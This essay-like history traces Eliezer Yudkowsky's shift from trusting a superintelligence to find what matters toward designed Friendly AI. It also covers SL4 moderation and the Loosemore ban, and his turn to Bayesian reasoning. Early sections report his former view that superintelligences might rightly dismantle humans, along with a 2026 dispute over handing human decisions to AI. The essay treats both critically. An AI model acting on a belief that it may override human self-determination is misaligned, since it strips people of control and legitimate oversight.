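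The orthogonality thesis is also limited, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Someone may accept that a superintelligent bench-builder is possible and still think a machine that learned about the world from people would probably pick up some of their values. But that would be a claim about how its makers had built and taught it, and they would have to check it. The FAQ's argument needed the stronger claim that intelligence would bring good values whatever the makers did.

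### How Yudkowsky withdrew the argument

Yudkowsky gave up the argument gradually. In a December 1999 message, he still wrote that a superhuman AI would be "a better judge than we are". He admitted that nobody knew what would happen after people created one, but thought doing so was probably better than keeping human minds in charge until they blew themselves up. This argument is more modest than the FAQ's because it compares two risks. It also assumes that survival is worth something, which someone with no idea what matters couldn't assume.

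In September 2000 Yudkowsky said he had changed his mind over the previous two years and now believed that programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". This is close to the compromise Bostrom had offered. It also gives up the idea that outcomes have zero value in a world without objective value, since default goals for such a world make sense only if it matters what happens there.

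The *Singularitarian Principles*, as revised in April 2001, show Yudkowsky halfway through the change. Under the principle of Apotheosis, he recalled being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and that this ethics would look like kindness and love. He now marked the first belief "probably true" and the second "unknown", and said that Friendly AI, his name for AI designed to be benevolent, had made things more complicated. He would choose endless growth for every human being if there was no ultimate good, but he refused to hope for anything that went against an ultimate good if one existed. If superintelligences decided to break people up for their atoms, he thought the superintelligences might be right, and that people who understood the issues as well as they did would agree.

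His *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document about designing benevolent AI, also dates from 2001. It treated benevolence as something that had to be designed, whereas the FAQ had expected good values to follow from intelligence. But he still did not advocate simply writing human values into a machine. In the *Principles* he explained that work on Friendly AI put so much emphasis on matching or exceeding human ability in philosophy because people might still be wrong about the basic questions.

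In January 2002, when a subscriber to one of the lists asked about the purpose of life, Yudkowsky still recommended the FAQ but called it "a bit obsolete". A few days later he approached its main question differently. He wrote that evolution has no deeper intentions but had accidentally produced creatures who look for a meaning of life instead of being content with the goals they were born with. To answer the question, one first had to explain why they ask it, because "until you understand where the question comes from, you don't understand the question."

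Explaining why people ask a question doesn't show that it has no answer. Evolution gave people a rough sense of number, and arithmetic is still true. But if evolution would have made people look for an ultimate purpose whether or not there is one, their looking for one is poor evidence that it exists.

### The error he identified

Yudkowsky described the error in his autobiographical posts of 2008, by which time he had adopted Bayesian standards of reasoning. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and in replies to readers of the series, he said that he had treated morality as mysterious. Right actions had seemed to him to have an indescribable rightness, which was simply a fact about them. He hadn't thought a human being could explain it, so he left the job to a superintelligence.

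He called this an example of the mind projection fallacy, which is mistaking a feature of one's own mind for a feature of the world. For example, someone bored by a book may think the boredom is in the book, although another reader finds it gripping. A reader of the posts compared "meaningful" to "taller", which makes no sense unless one says taller than what.

The fallacy explains why the FAQ's argument seemed so natural to him. If what is right doesn't depend on people at all, the best plan is to build the most intelligent mind possible to discover it. But if it depends partly on what people care about, a machine with no information about people is missing some of the evidence it needs.

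He also criticised his earlier modesty. He had thought himself cautious because he admitted he might be wrong, but he had staked everything on one possibility and had no plan for what to do if he was wrong. This criticism applies well to the FAQ's argument, which begins by admitting complete ignorance about what matters, which sounds humble, but ends by recommending an irreversible step on behalf of everyone alive.

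One reader thought Yudkowsky had now gone too far the other way. If human values contain moral mistakes, the reader worried, as they did when most people accepted slavery, a machine built to serve those values might preserve the mistakes forever. Yudkowsky thought the reader was still looking for a mysterious essence of rightness. But the worry doesn't depend on such an essence, because people can ask what they would think if they knew more, and fear that a machine will act on their opinions before they have improved them.

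Like the story of his childhood, this is Yudkowsky's own retrospective account. He called his younger self "Eliezer1997", as if writing about someone else, and agreed with readers that memory is unreliable. The mailing-list messages are better evidence. They confirm that he changed his mind, and they show that by March 1999 Bostrom and Fabulich had told him about the two main faults in the FAQ's argument, which left it to a superintelligence to find out what matters.

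### A dispute among AI companies in 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent machines. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some people at the AI company Anthropic thought humans should. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warning against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

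According to Castro (2026), in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". This objection differs from Bostrom's and Fabulich's because it would still apply to a machine that knew what was good and cared about it, since making better decisions than an elected government would not give the machine democratic legitimacy.

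## Rules of argument on the Singularitarian and SL4 mailing lists

Twelve days after Fabulich attacked the argument from unknown values, Yudkowsky announced the Singularitarian mailing list, where objections like Fabulich's were mostly off topic. His charter for the list set out who could join, how members could disagree and which questions they had to take elsewhere. He carried some of these ideas over to SL4, and in 2006 he removed a persistent critic from that list.

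### Admission and removal

Yudkowsky approved every member of the 1999 list himself. Applicants could send him their intended first post, some information about themselves, or a reason he should be "begging" them to join. He feared a "nightmare scenario" in which enthusiastic idiots would post wildly impractical proposals, argue with every message on ideological grounds and drive the serious people away. He thought the first messages would decide the list's fate, because good posters attract more good posters. Screening also let members discuss, in some confidence, unfinished business ideas or private matters such as their incomes.

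Good reasoning was only one of the things he screened for. He wanted people with "time, brains, influence, or money", and he was less strict with those who offered what the group lacked. Singularitarians had plenty of brains and not much money, so he would relax the requirement of dedication for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. People with nothing scarce to offer had to meet the strictest standards of intelligence, practicality and manners. A rich newcomer could therefore probably make weaker arguments than a poor one and still be accepted. But the policy also let in people who were only half convinced, so it wasn't simply a test of agreement.

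Members who published private messages, or who could not "spell properly, reason properly, or remain on-topic", faced immediate removal and a "gentle referral" to the Extropians list. Yudkowsky's reason was that he didn't want to spend the list's time teaching beginners about online manners or advanced technology, which is sensible for a small working group. But reasoning is much harder to judge than spelling, because two people who disagree often each think the other is reasoning badly. Yudkowsky gave no test for proper reasoning and no way to appeal.

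### How members could disagree

A member who found a mistake in someone's reasoning could reply with the tag RATN in the subject line. Ideally the reply began with the name of the fallacy or rhetorical trick. For example, if someone recommended a company only because a famous investor liked it, a critic could begin with "appeal to authority". Yudkowsky accepted that nobody could outlaw angry exchanges, but he asked people using the tag to stick to errors of logic and fact. He also encouraged bystanders to say who was right, so that that person could stop arguing without seeming to concede.

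Naming an error makes a criticism easier to check, because readers can compare the error's definition with the message. But the name doesn't prove that anyone made the error. For example, a message can be labeled an appeal to authority even though trusting an authority is often reasonable. Bystanders can also misjudge an argument, since they will side with whoever holds a mistaken assumption if nearly everyone on the list shares it.

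Members could also post articles on wider subjects such as strategy. One person could respond and the author could reply, as in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, but the exchange had to stop there. Anyone with more to say could continue on the Extropians list or post a counter-article of equal quality at least a week after the first. Yudkowsky gave no separate reason for this limit, but it fits his wish for a list that busy people could follow without feeling obliged to argue. Proposals for projects and businesses were exempt because members needed to discuss them at length.

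The limit prevents long quarrels, but it gives authors the last word. Suppose Ann describes a plan for an AI, Ben objects that it needs too much memory, and Ann replies that memory will soon be ten times cheaper. If Ben knows her forecast is wrong, he has to wait and write a whole article to say so.

Members could hold a vote to find out who had "won" an argument, or to check that they had at least 80 per cent support before claiming that "Singularitarians think" something. Yudkowsky told them to include an option for people who considered the subject unsuitable for a consensus, and said the result would bind nobody. Requiring 80 per cent support would stop one loud member from speaking for everyone, which was a danger in a movement with one dominant writer.

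A vote counts only members who are still on the list, though. If 70 of 100 members support a claim, it falls short. If 15 of the other 30 then leave, 70 of 85 (82 per cent) support it, and it passes even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Questions for another list

Yudkowsky excluded debate about philosophy, ethics, morality and whether a future is desirable in principle. He also excluded techniques for personal improvement and any question that didn't bear on an immediate choice. He called these questions "entirely legitimate" but left them to the Extropians, who already discussed them constantly. Members could still briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, and argue as much as they liked about any Singularity topic too sensitive for a public list.

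The exclusion of personal improvement as a topic is odd, because it seems to cover techniques for reasoning better. Members could be removed for reasoning badly and could point out one another's errors, but they were supposed to go elsewhere to discuss how to reason well.

There is a good case for these exclusions, since a group working on a project can't debate at every meeting whether the project is needed. Max More's ideal of keeping every belief open to criticism doesn't require every group to hear every criticism, as long as people can raise it somewhere. They could raise it on the Extropians list, which Yudkowsky expected most applicants to be reading already.

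But this defence works only if the debate elsewhere can affect the work, as a town council's debate can when the council has the power to cancel a bridge. If an argument on the Extropians list convinced five Singularitarians that creating a superintelligence would be a mistake, they would have little reason to stay on a list for helping to create one. If they did stay, they could mention their objection only briefly. The other members would carry on as before.

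Yudkowsky didn't regard the rules as absolute. He wrote that controlling the membership gave him no authority to decide who was a Singularitarian, "only the job of guessing". He also wrote that proven posters could treat his list of topics as a suggestion. Newcomers, who were the most likely to bring an outsider's doubts, first had to show that they could follow the list, so they had the least freedom to raise those doubts.

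### Shock levels on SL4

SL4 allowed speculation about superintelligence, but Yudkowsky limited it by assuming that subscribers could already discuss such ideas calmly. The lower levels of his future shock scale run from zero, for people comfortable with the technology around them, through ideas such as virtual reality, greatly extended life and nanotechnology. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, he argued that most people can't think coherently about technology too many levels above what they already know. He started SL4 so that people could discuss the most shocking ideas without this problem.

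*Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". It suggested that they had probably found their level if lower ones seemed boring and higher ones flaky. It added that no level was "correct".

The scale is useful for planning a conversation. Someone still wondering whether nanotechnology breaks the laws of physics will struggle to follow an argument about what a superintelligence would do with it. But calmness about an idea is poor evidence of good reasoning, because people also become calm about an idea when they often hear it from friends. The scale also makes it easy to dismiss critics. If ideas above a person's level always look flaky to them, a subscriber can blame someone's doubts about superintelligence on a low shock level without checking whether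 the doubts are justified.

Yudkowsky also moderated SL4. *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which announced the list's first live chat, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. Advanced topics usually took priority over going over the basics again. This saved experienced members a lot of repetition, but it also made a newcomer who thought the basics were wrong hard to tell from one who hadn't learned them.

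### Crocker's rules

Subscribers could also invite one another to be blunt by declaring that they were operating by Crocker's rules. The custom, which Extropians were already debating in 1999, is named after the programmer Lee Daniel Crocker, an early contributor to Wikipedia. Kuhn's *I declare Crocker's Rules today* quotes the standard definition, under which people who make this declaration allow others to "optimize their messages for information, not for being nice". They accept full responsibility for their own minds, so if they take offence, it is their own fault.

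Crocker's rules apply only to people who choose them. If Ann declares them, Ben may tell her in his first sentence that her plan won't work, but she still owes him ordinary politeness unless he has declared them too. Histre's *Crocker's Rules* preserves some of the explanation on SL4's website, which called the rules "a discipline, not a privilege". The rules let people stop worrying about whether a message was insulting, but didn't give them permission to insult anyone.

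In September 1999 another Extropian borrowed a maxim from computer engineering and suggested that people be careful in what they send and tolerant in what they accept. Crocker replied that he tried to do that. He objected to people so fragile that they took offence at the honest content of a message, whatever its tone. He agreed that politeness had evolved for good reasons, but added that pain had too, and that people could transcend both.

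Crocker was right that fear of giving offence can keep people from hearing useful criticism. His comparison with pain also suggests a reason for caution, because people who can't feel pain tend to injure themselves badly. Politeness can lead critics to check whether they have understood the other person before they call an idea stupid. Crocker's rules protect blunt critics from complaints about tone, but they don't make the criticism more accurate.

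### The Linda problem

The list's best-known dispute began on 3 May 2006, when a subscriber asked Yudkowsky about Kurzweil's predictions. Yudkowsky replied with part of a chapter he had written on biases in judging risk. The excerpt described an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who told students about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They then asked the students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was also an active feminist.

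Of 142 undergraduates, 85 per cent judged that a woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This breaks a basic rule of probability, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If 50 women in a thousand are bank tellers and 40 of those are feminists, then 5 per cent of the women are bank tellers and 4 per cent are feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil had made it by putting "far, far too many details" into *The Singularity Is Near*, since each one gave him another chance to be wrong.

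Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, objected about two hours later. He argued in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (Loosemore, 2006) that people given these two options naturally take the plain "bank teller" to mean one who is *not* a feminist. On that reading, the students' answer is sensible. He thought the experiment showed people's sophisticated ability to work out what a questioner means, and warned that AI researchers who saw thought as mainly judging probabilities might overlook such abilities.

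His explanation is plausible for Linda, but it doesn't work for another experiment in Yudkowsky's message. Researchers described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if the sequence they chose came up somewhere in twenty rolls. The choices included RGRRR and GRGRRR. Of 125 students, 65 per cent chose the second, presumably because it has more green in it. But GRGRRR is just RGRRR with a green in front, so it can't come up without the shorter sequence. Starting from any given roll, the chances are

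P(RGRRR) = 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/243, or about 0.8 per cent

P(GRGRRR) = 2/3 × 2/243 = 4/729, or about 0.5 per cent

The questioner's meaning is clear here. When researchers explained the point, 76 per cent of the students agreed and switched, so most accepted that they had made a mistake.

Loosemore did try to explain a third experiment. One group of students judged the chance of a flood killing more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and another judged the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities. Loosemore suggested that the first group simply hadn't thought of earthquakes. That may well explain the error, but the estimates would still be wrong. He admitted that this was only a possible explanation, which someone would have to test.

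He made a better point about forecasts, which was that a futurist who lists several details may be describing different ways something could happen, not claiming that all of them will. If two independent routes to superintelligence each have a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Adding alternatives like these makes a forecast more probable. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for such objections. He admitted that people could make the same complaint about a detailed physics textbook, and that he really ought to show that one of Kurzweil's details was wrong.

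### Loosemore's removal

Yudkowsky dismissed the explanation of the Linda experiment as an old one that researchers had disproved many times, and told Loosemore to read the literature. Loosemore replied that he had discussed these questions for years with psychologists such as Mike Oaksford. He added that he had just tried the dice problem and chosen the wrong sequence, because he was rushing and had noticed the proportions of the colours but not the lengths of the sequences.

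On 25 August Yudkowsky wrote that this was exactly the standard result and its standard explanation, which is that people judge how well a sequence resembles the die instead of how probable it is. He concluded that Loosemore couldn't have read much of the research. He also corrected Loosemore's description of the field. Its researchers thought these mental shortcuts often worked well, rather than being simply stupid, and studied the errors to find out how the shortcuts operated. The two men disagreed less on this than their tone suggests, since Loosemore also thought the students' mistakes came from useful abilities.

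Yudkowsky had less evidence for his claim that Loosemore didn't know who worked in the field. Loosemore had named eleven researchers, and Yudkowsky had looked up two. One of the others, Barbara Mellers, had published experiments with Kahneman on the conjunction fallacy in 2001.

The next day, Loosemore reposted his May essay to the list under a new title, as part nine of a series (*Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, 2006). A moderator could reasonably object to this on a list for focused discussion, regardless of who was right about Linda.

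Yudkowsky banned Loosemore from SL4 that August. Yudkowsky believed that Loosemore had misrepresented his expertise, while Loosemore denied any dishonesty and said that Yudkowsky had quoted him out of context. Loosemore also said that he had just offered to let an outside expert, whom anyone on the list could propose, settle the dispute, and that he would have accepted the verdict. He thought Yudkowsky had banned him to avoid this.

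These accounts are not enough to establish Yudkowsky's motives, but gaps in someone's reading are weak evidence of lying. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his message of 25 August, when he declined to accuse Loosemore of bluffing because he thought Loosemore didn't know the field existed. Yudkowsky himself had learned of it only in 2003. He was right about the dice, but a person can be wrong about one body of research and still have useful criticisms of someone else's approach to AI. Some subscribers who thought Yudkowsky had argued better still considered the ban excessive.

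### Good reasoning or agreement?

Disagreeing with Yudkowsky didn't automatically get people removed from SL4. In June 2006 he argued there with Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 building superintelligent machines that value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky said that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but that he had singled Hibbard out for criticism in a paper because Hibbard had published the comment he wanted to quote. Nine days later Hibbard was still telling the list that Yudkowsky had failed to demonstrate a general problem. But the two men were also copying their messages to several other lists, so removing Hibbard from SL4 would not have ended the argument.

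Hibbard's case makes it unlikely that Yudkowsky wanted only members who agreed with him about everything. The rules seem to have favoured mainly people who shared his starting points and argued in a way he recognised as competent. These qualities overlap with good reasoning, but a critic of the starting points can easily seem incompetent to someone who accepts them. This risk is greatest when the moderator is also taking part in the argument, as Yudkowsky was with Loosemore. He had to judge whether Loosemore was reasoning badly or was merely unpersuaded, and he had an obvious interest in the answer.

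Loosemore's offer of an outside judge would have reduced this problem. The two men disagreed partly about what the research had found and who counted as an expert on it, and an expert could have told them both. Some people later called the offer obnoxious, arguing that facts and logic should settle a scientific question without an authority. Psychologists had already used a similar method in the same field. Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig disagreed about whether people still commit the conjunction fallacy when questions are about numbers of people instead of probabilities. For the 2001 study, they designed experiments together, with Mellers as the arbiter.

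## The adoption of Bayesian reasoning, 2003 to 2009

In his mailing-list rules, Yudkowsky told members to reason properly but gave no test of whether they did. From 2003 he promoted the view that people reason well if their beliefs change with the evidence as probability theory requires. He came to think that the same test applied to machines, however intelligent.

### Bayes' theorem

The main rule of this standard is Bayes' theorem. Yudkowsky (2003) introduced it with a medical problem in *Bayes' Theorem*, a tutorial for readers who know only simple arithmetic. One per cent of forty-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of women who have cancer and for 9.6 per cent of women who don't. The reader has to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

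Most doctors in the studies he cited answered 70 to 80 per cent, and only about 15 per cent answered correctly. Among 10,000 women, 100 would have cancer, and 80 of those would test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 would also test positive. So 80 of the roughly 1,030 women who tested positive would have cancer, or about 7.8 per cent. The doctors had confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

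Let H stand for the hypothesis that she has cancer and E for the evidence, a positive result. Read P(H|E) as "the probability of H, given E". The theorem is then

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not H) × P(E|not H)]

= (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The prior, P(H), is the probability before the test, and the posterior, P(H|E), is the probability after it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely E is if H is true than if H is false. Here the ratio is 0.8 to 0.096, or about 8 to 1. If healthy women also tested positive 80 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 1 to 1 and the test would be useless.

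Yudkowsky used Bayes' theorem to explain what is wrong with some everyday arguments. He had asked people in an online chat whether they expected a nuclear war within twenty years. One said no, but expected biological warfare to kill "99.4%" of humanity within ten. When asked why not 100 per cent, he answered, "Because I'm an optimist." He would be just as likely to be an optimist whether or not everyone was about to die, so his optimism was not evidence about whether they would.

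Bayes' theorem also provides a way to work out how confident to be, which was missing from pancritical rationalism's advice to stay open to criticism. Yudkowsky treated Popper's method of falsification as a special case of the theorem. If an observation is 10,000 times more likely when a theory is false than when it is true, observing it almost rules out the theory. A successful prediction usually counts for much less, because other theories may predict the same thing. For example, Newton's theory of gravity made many successful predictions, but Einstein's later theory accounted for them too.

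Applying the theorem to the Singularity is harder than applying it to cancer, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Suppose Ann starts with a prior of 1 per cent that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and Ben starts with 50 per cent. They then see evidence that is five times more likely if it will arrive by then than if it won't. Ann moves to about 5 per cent and Ben to about 83 per cent. Both have applied the theorem correctly, but their estimates still differ enough to support very different plans.

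### A score that rewards honesty

If a probability is a degree of belief, people need a way to tell good degrees of belief from bad ones. In *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky (2005) proposed scoring them as if they were bets.

Paying forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes that rain is 60 per cent likely, and says so, can expect an average payment of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she claims to be certain of rain, she can expect 0.6.

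Yudkowsky instead used the logarithm of that probability. The scores are all zero or below, and those closer to zero are better. Using logarithms to base 2, the forecaster can now expect

honest 60 per cent: 0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ −0.97

exaggerated 90 per cent: 0.6 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −1.42

If she claims to be certain and is wrong, her score is minus infinity. Her best policy is to say exactly what she believes.

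Other rules also reward honesty, including one based on the square of the error. Yudkowsky preferred the logarithm because it gives the same total whether two predictions are scored separately or as a single combined prediction. This is because probabilities multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) adds the argument that no other rule both rewards honesty and depends solely on the probability given to the actual result. Three researchers had proved this for smooth rules half a century earlier, and the article shows that it holds without assuming smoothness. It also notes that the logarithmic rule is less widely used than one might expect.

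Yudkowsky compared two people who answer ten yes-or-no questions. One knows nothing about the subject and states 50 per cent confidence in every answer. The other states 90 per cent confidence every time and gets eight right. The table adds two more people who also get eight right.

| Confidence in each answer | Probability given to the ten actual results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0010 | −10.0 |
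| 80% | 0.0067 | −7.2 |
| 90% | 0.0043 | −7.9 |
| 99% | 0.00009 | −13.4 |

The ignorant forecaster, who says 50 per cent to everything, is perfectly calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. The forecaster who says 90 per cent is overconfident but still scores better, because she can partly tell true answers from false ones. She would have scored better still by saying 80 per cent, but saying 99 per cent would have scored much worse than 50. Yudkowsky called saying 50 per cent to everything "the cheater's way out" and concluded that rationality isn't the same as modesty.

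He applied this to someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI built in a basement will take the Sun apart within ten years, with every day equally likely. This person should give tomorrow's sunrise a probability of about 99.98 per cent. It would be dishonest to give a higher number, even if it sounded more sensible, or a lower one, even if it sounded more humble.

The score also explains why vagueness is a fault. Suppose one theory gives a 90 per cent chance that a measurement will be exactly 51, and another gives a 90 per cent chance that it will be in the fifties. If the result is 51, both are right, but the second theory spread its 90 per cent evenly over ten numbers and so gave 51 only 9 per cent. The result therefore favours the first by 10 to 1. By this measure, Hanson was right to complain when Vinge weakened his claim to advances "qualitatively less understandable"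 than those of the past, because a forecast that fits almost any future gains almost no support from what actually happens.

However, a score means little until a forecaster has answered many questions. Someone who in 2000 gave the Singularity a 30 per cent chance of happening by 2010 would have scored −0.51, and someone who gave it 2 per cent would have scored −0.03, which favours the second forecaster by only 1.4 to 1. People can check their calibration on elections and exchange rates, but they must assume that it carries over to superintelligence.

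### From a tool to a law

At first Yudkowsky saw Bayes's theorem as one useful technique among many. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he came to call himself a "Bayesian" through an argument about a puzzle. A mathematician with two children mentions that "at least one" is a boy, and the solver must find the probability that both are.

A mother of two says that at least one of her children is a boy, and the problem is to find the chance that both are boys. The usual answer is 1/3, since three of the four equally likely families (boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl) include a boy, and only one of those three has two. That is correct if someone asked her whether she had a boy. But if she chose what to mention, a mother of one boy and one girl might just as easily have said "at least one girl". Each mixed family then counts half as much as the boy-boy family,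 and the chance of two boys is 1 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1/2. Yudkowsky answered 1/2. When someone told him that orthodox statisticians wouldn't guess how likely she was to say either thing, he replied that they were guessing too, since 1/3 assumes that she was certain to mention the boy.

He was right that both answers depend on an assumption, but the theorem doesn't justify the one he chose. A commenter on *My Bayesian Enlightenment* pointed out that the mathematician might come from a culture where having a son is important. If she had a boy and a girl, she would then probably mention the boy, and the answer would move back towards 1/3.

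Yudkowsky's view changed when he read *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes presented probability theory as a set of rules that nobody can break without contradiction. Yudkowsky wrote that people who have to approximate the rules because exact calculation takes too long are still "doing less than optimal". He decided that his own ideas about AI fell far short of this standard, so he abandoned them and began to study probability and decision theory.

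He now believed that intelligence has mathematical laws, which he had previously doubted. In the 2003 tutorial he had already compared Bayes' theorem to thermodynamics. Thermodynamics limits how much work any engine can get from a difference in temperature, and Bayes' theorem limits how much anyone can learn from a piece of evidence. If a mind works by turning evidence into accurate beliefs, this limit is the same for a brain and a computer. A superintelligence that saw only the mammogram and knew only the three percentages would also have to answer 7.8 per cent.

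This weakens the claim that superhuman minds are completely unknowable, because people would know one rule that such a mind's beliefs should follow. But a superintelligence would probably notice much more in the scan than "positive", and people couldn't use the theorem to work out what. The theorem also doesn't determine the mind's goals, so Bostrom's bench-building machine could be a perfect Bayesian.

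Some readers doubted that the rules of probability were as inescapable as Yudkowsky thought. The usual argument for them is a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which shows that any method of grading beliefs with numbers must be equivalent to probability if it meets certain conditions. The commenter Larry D'Anna knew of no full statement of the theorem that came close to supporting Yudkowsky's description. This objection is a good one because people can reject the conditions, for example if they doubt that a single number can express both how likely something is and how little they know about it.

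Yudkowsky had been more cautious in 2006, when he published a list of twelve virtues for people who want to be rational. He asked them to let each piece of evidence move their beliefs by exactly the right amount, and thought that even those who couldn't do the calculation should know that it exists. He wrote that humility means preparing for one's own mistakes, and that people who admit they are fallible and then do nothing about it are only boasting. Under the last virtue, which has no name, he made a point that Max More could have agreed with, that any description of rationality, including "Bayesian decision theory", might be wrong, and that comparing the description with itself would never reveal the mistake.

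### Mistakes nobody can learn from

Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for wanting people to reason by explicit rules. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft chapter for a 2008 book, he argued that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if people do destroy it, it will probably be by mistake. People usually learn from their mistakes, but nobody survives extinction to learn from it. Experience can even mislead them. People who live on flood plains tend to assume that the worst flood they remember is the worst possible, and humanity has never been through an extinction. The best remaining evidence about how people will misjudge such risks comes from experiments on how they misjudge other things.

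Yudkowsky's main example was the conjunction fallacy, the error in the Linda problem that he and Loosemore argued about on SL4. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) traced it to a habit of judging probability by resemblance. In a longer version of the problem, they gave 88 undergraduates the description of Linda with eight statements about her present life, and asked how closely she resembled a typical member of the group each statement described. 85 per cent ranked "active in the feminist movement" above "feminist bank teller", and that above "bank teller".

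That order is reasonable for resemblance, which can increase as a description gets longer, but adding detail can't make a description more probable. When the researchers asked students with no statistical training to rank the same statements by probability, 89 per cent still put "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". So did 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability.

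Loosemore had suggested that people take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* cites a version of the experiment that tests this. Each of 86 people saw either "bank teller" or "feminist bank teller", along with five other statements, so nothing suggested a contrast between the two. With 1 as the most probable, "feminist bank teller" still got an average rank of 3.3, against 4.4 for "bank teller". Loosemore's explanation may account for some of the original answers, but not for these.

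A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) heard Yudkowsky describe the conjunction fallacy at a conference and found the example ridiculous, because "Plausible does not mean probable". The distinction is correct, but Tversky and Kahneman had asked about probability, and most students also chose the less likely sequence of dice rolls when they could win money. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) give a better reason to doubt how much the fallacy matters. They repeated the Linda experiment and found that people made fewer errors when they had a small financial incentive, and fewer still when they could discuss the question with others.

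Experts also make this error when forecasting. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that break *and* a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

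Yudkowsky thought that this habit makes people too easy to reassure. An argument that a technology is safe because seven safeguards will all work can sound solid when each has a 90 per cent chance of working, but the chance that all seven work is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several separate dangers will occur. If there are seven independent ways for humanity to die out, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 52 per cent.

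The argument applies equally to the Singularitarians' own hopes. A plan to start an AI industry, build a superintelligence and have it turn out benevolent by 2010 has several steps, and each one makes the whole plan less likely to succeed.

### From SL4 to LessWrong

According to LessWrong's account of its own history, Yudkowsky failed to teach people on SL4 to use Bayes' theorem and went largely quiet there to work on AI safety himself. When that work went more slowly than he had hoped, he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought it required, until there was a lasting community that could find and train new researchers. These stages probably overlapped, since he published his tutorial on Bayesian reasoning in 2003 and was still arguing about the Linda problem on SL4 in 2006.

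Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew Yudkowsky in those years, gave a similar explanation in *Superintelligence* (2015). He wrote that Yudkowsky became increasingly struck by how easily people fool themselves and began to wonder whether human rationality was good enough to create an AI that would stay friendly. In Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky's interest in rationality grew largely out of that worry.

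Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky's blog with Hanson, let him introduce one idea at a time and build on it in later posts, whereas on a mailing list he had to explain the basics again whenever a new subscriber objected. From 2009, LessWrong let other people write posts and readers vote on them. The new audience didn't have to care about superintelligence. A reader could learn about the conjunction fallacy, for example, to make better decisions about money or medicine.

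### Too much to calculate

The most common practical objection is that nobody can reason this way. To apply Bayes' theorem exactly to 30 yes-or-no questions that may all affect one another, a person needs a probability for every combination of answers, and there are more than a billion. For 300 questions there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so even a superintelligence would run into the same problem once there were enough questions.

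Some readers of *My Bayesian Enlightenment* pointed out that Bayesian answers can be too hard to compute. One said he would abandon Bayesian methods if he starved before he could use them to work out the most nutritious thing to eat. Another wrote that a "sub-optimal answer you can compute" is better than an optimal one that you can't. He had just given a talk on a method for predicting what newly discovered genes do. Its inventors ignored a possible connection between two of the facts they used because including it would have been too difficult.

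Someone replied that people who want to build a locomotive should understand Carnot engines. A Carnot engine is an imaginary machine with the highest efficiency physics allows. Nobody can build one, but engineers can use the idea to see where real engines lose energy. Similarly, someone who understands the full calculation knows what a shortcut leaves out. For example, the genetic method's inventors could say exactly which connection they had ignored and why they thought it was safe to ignore.

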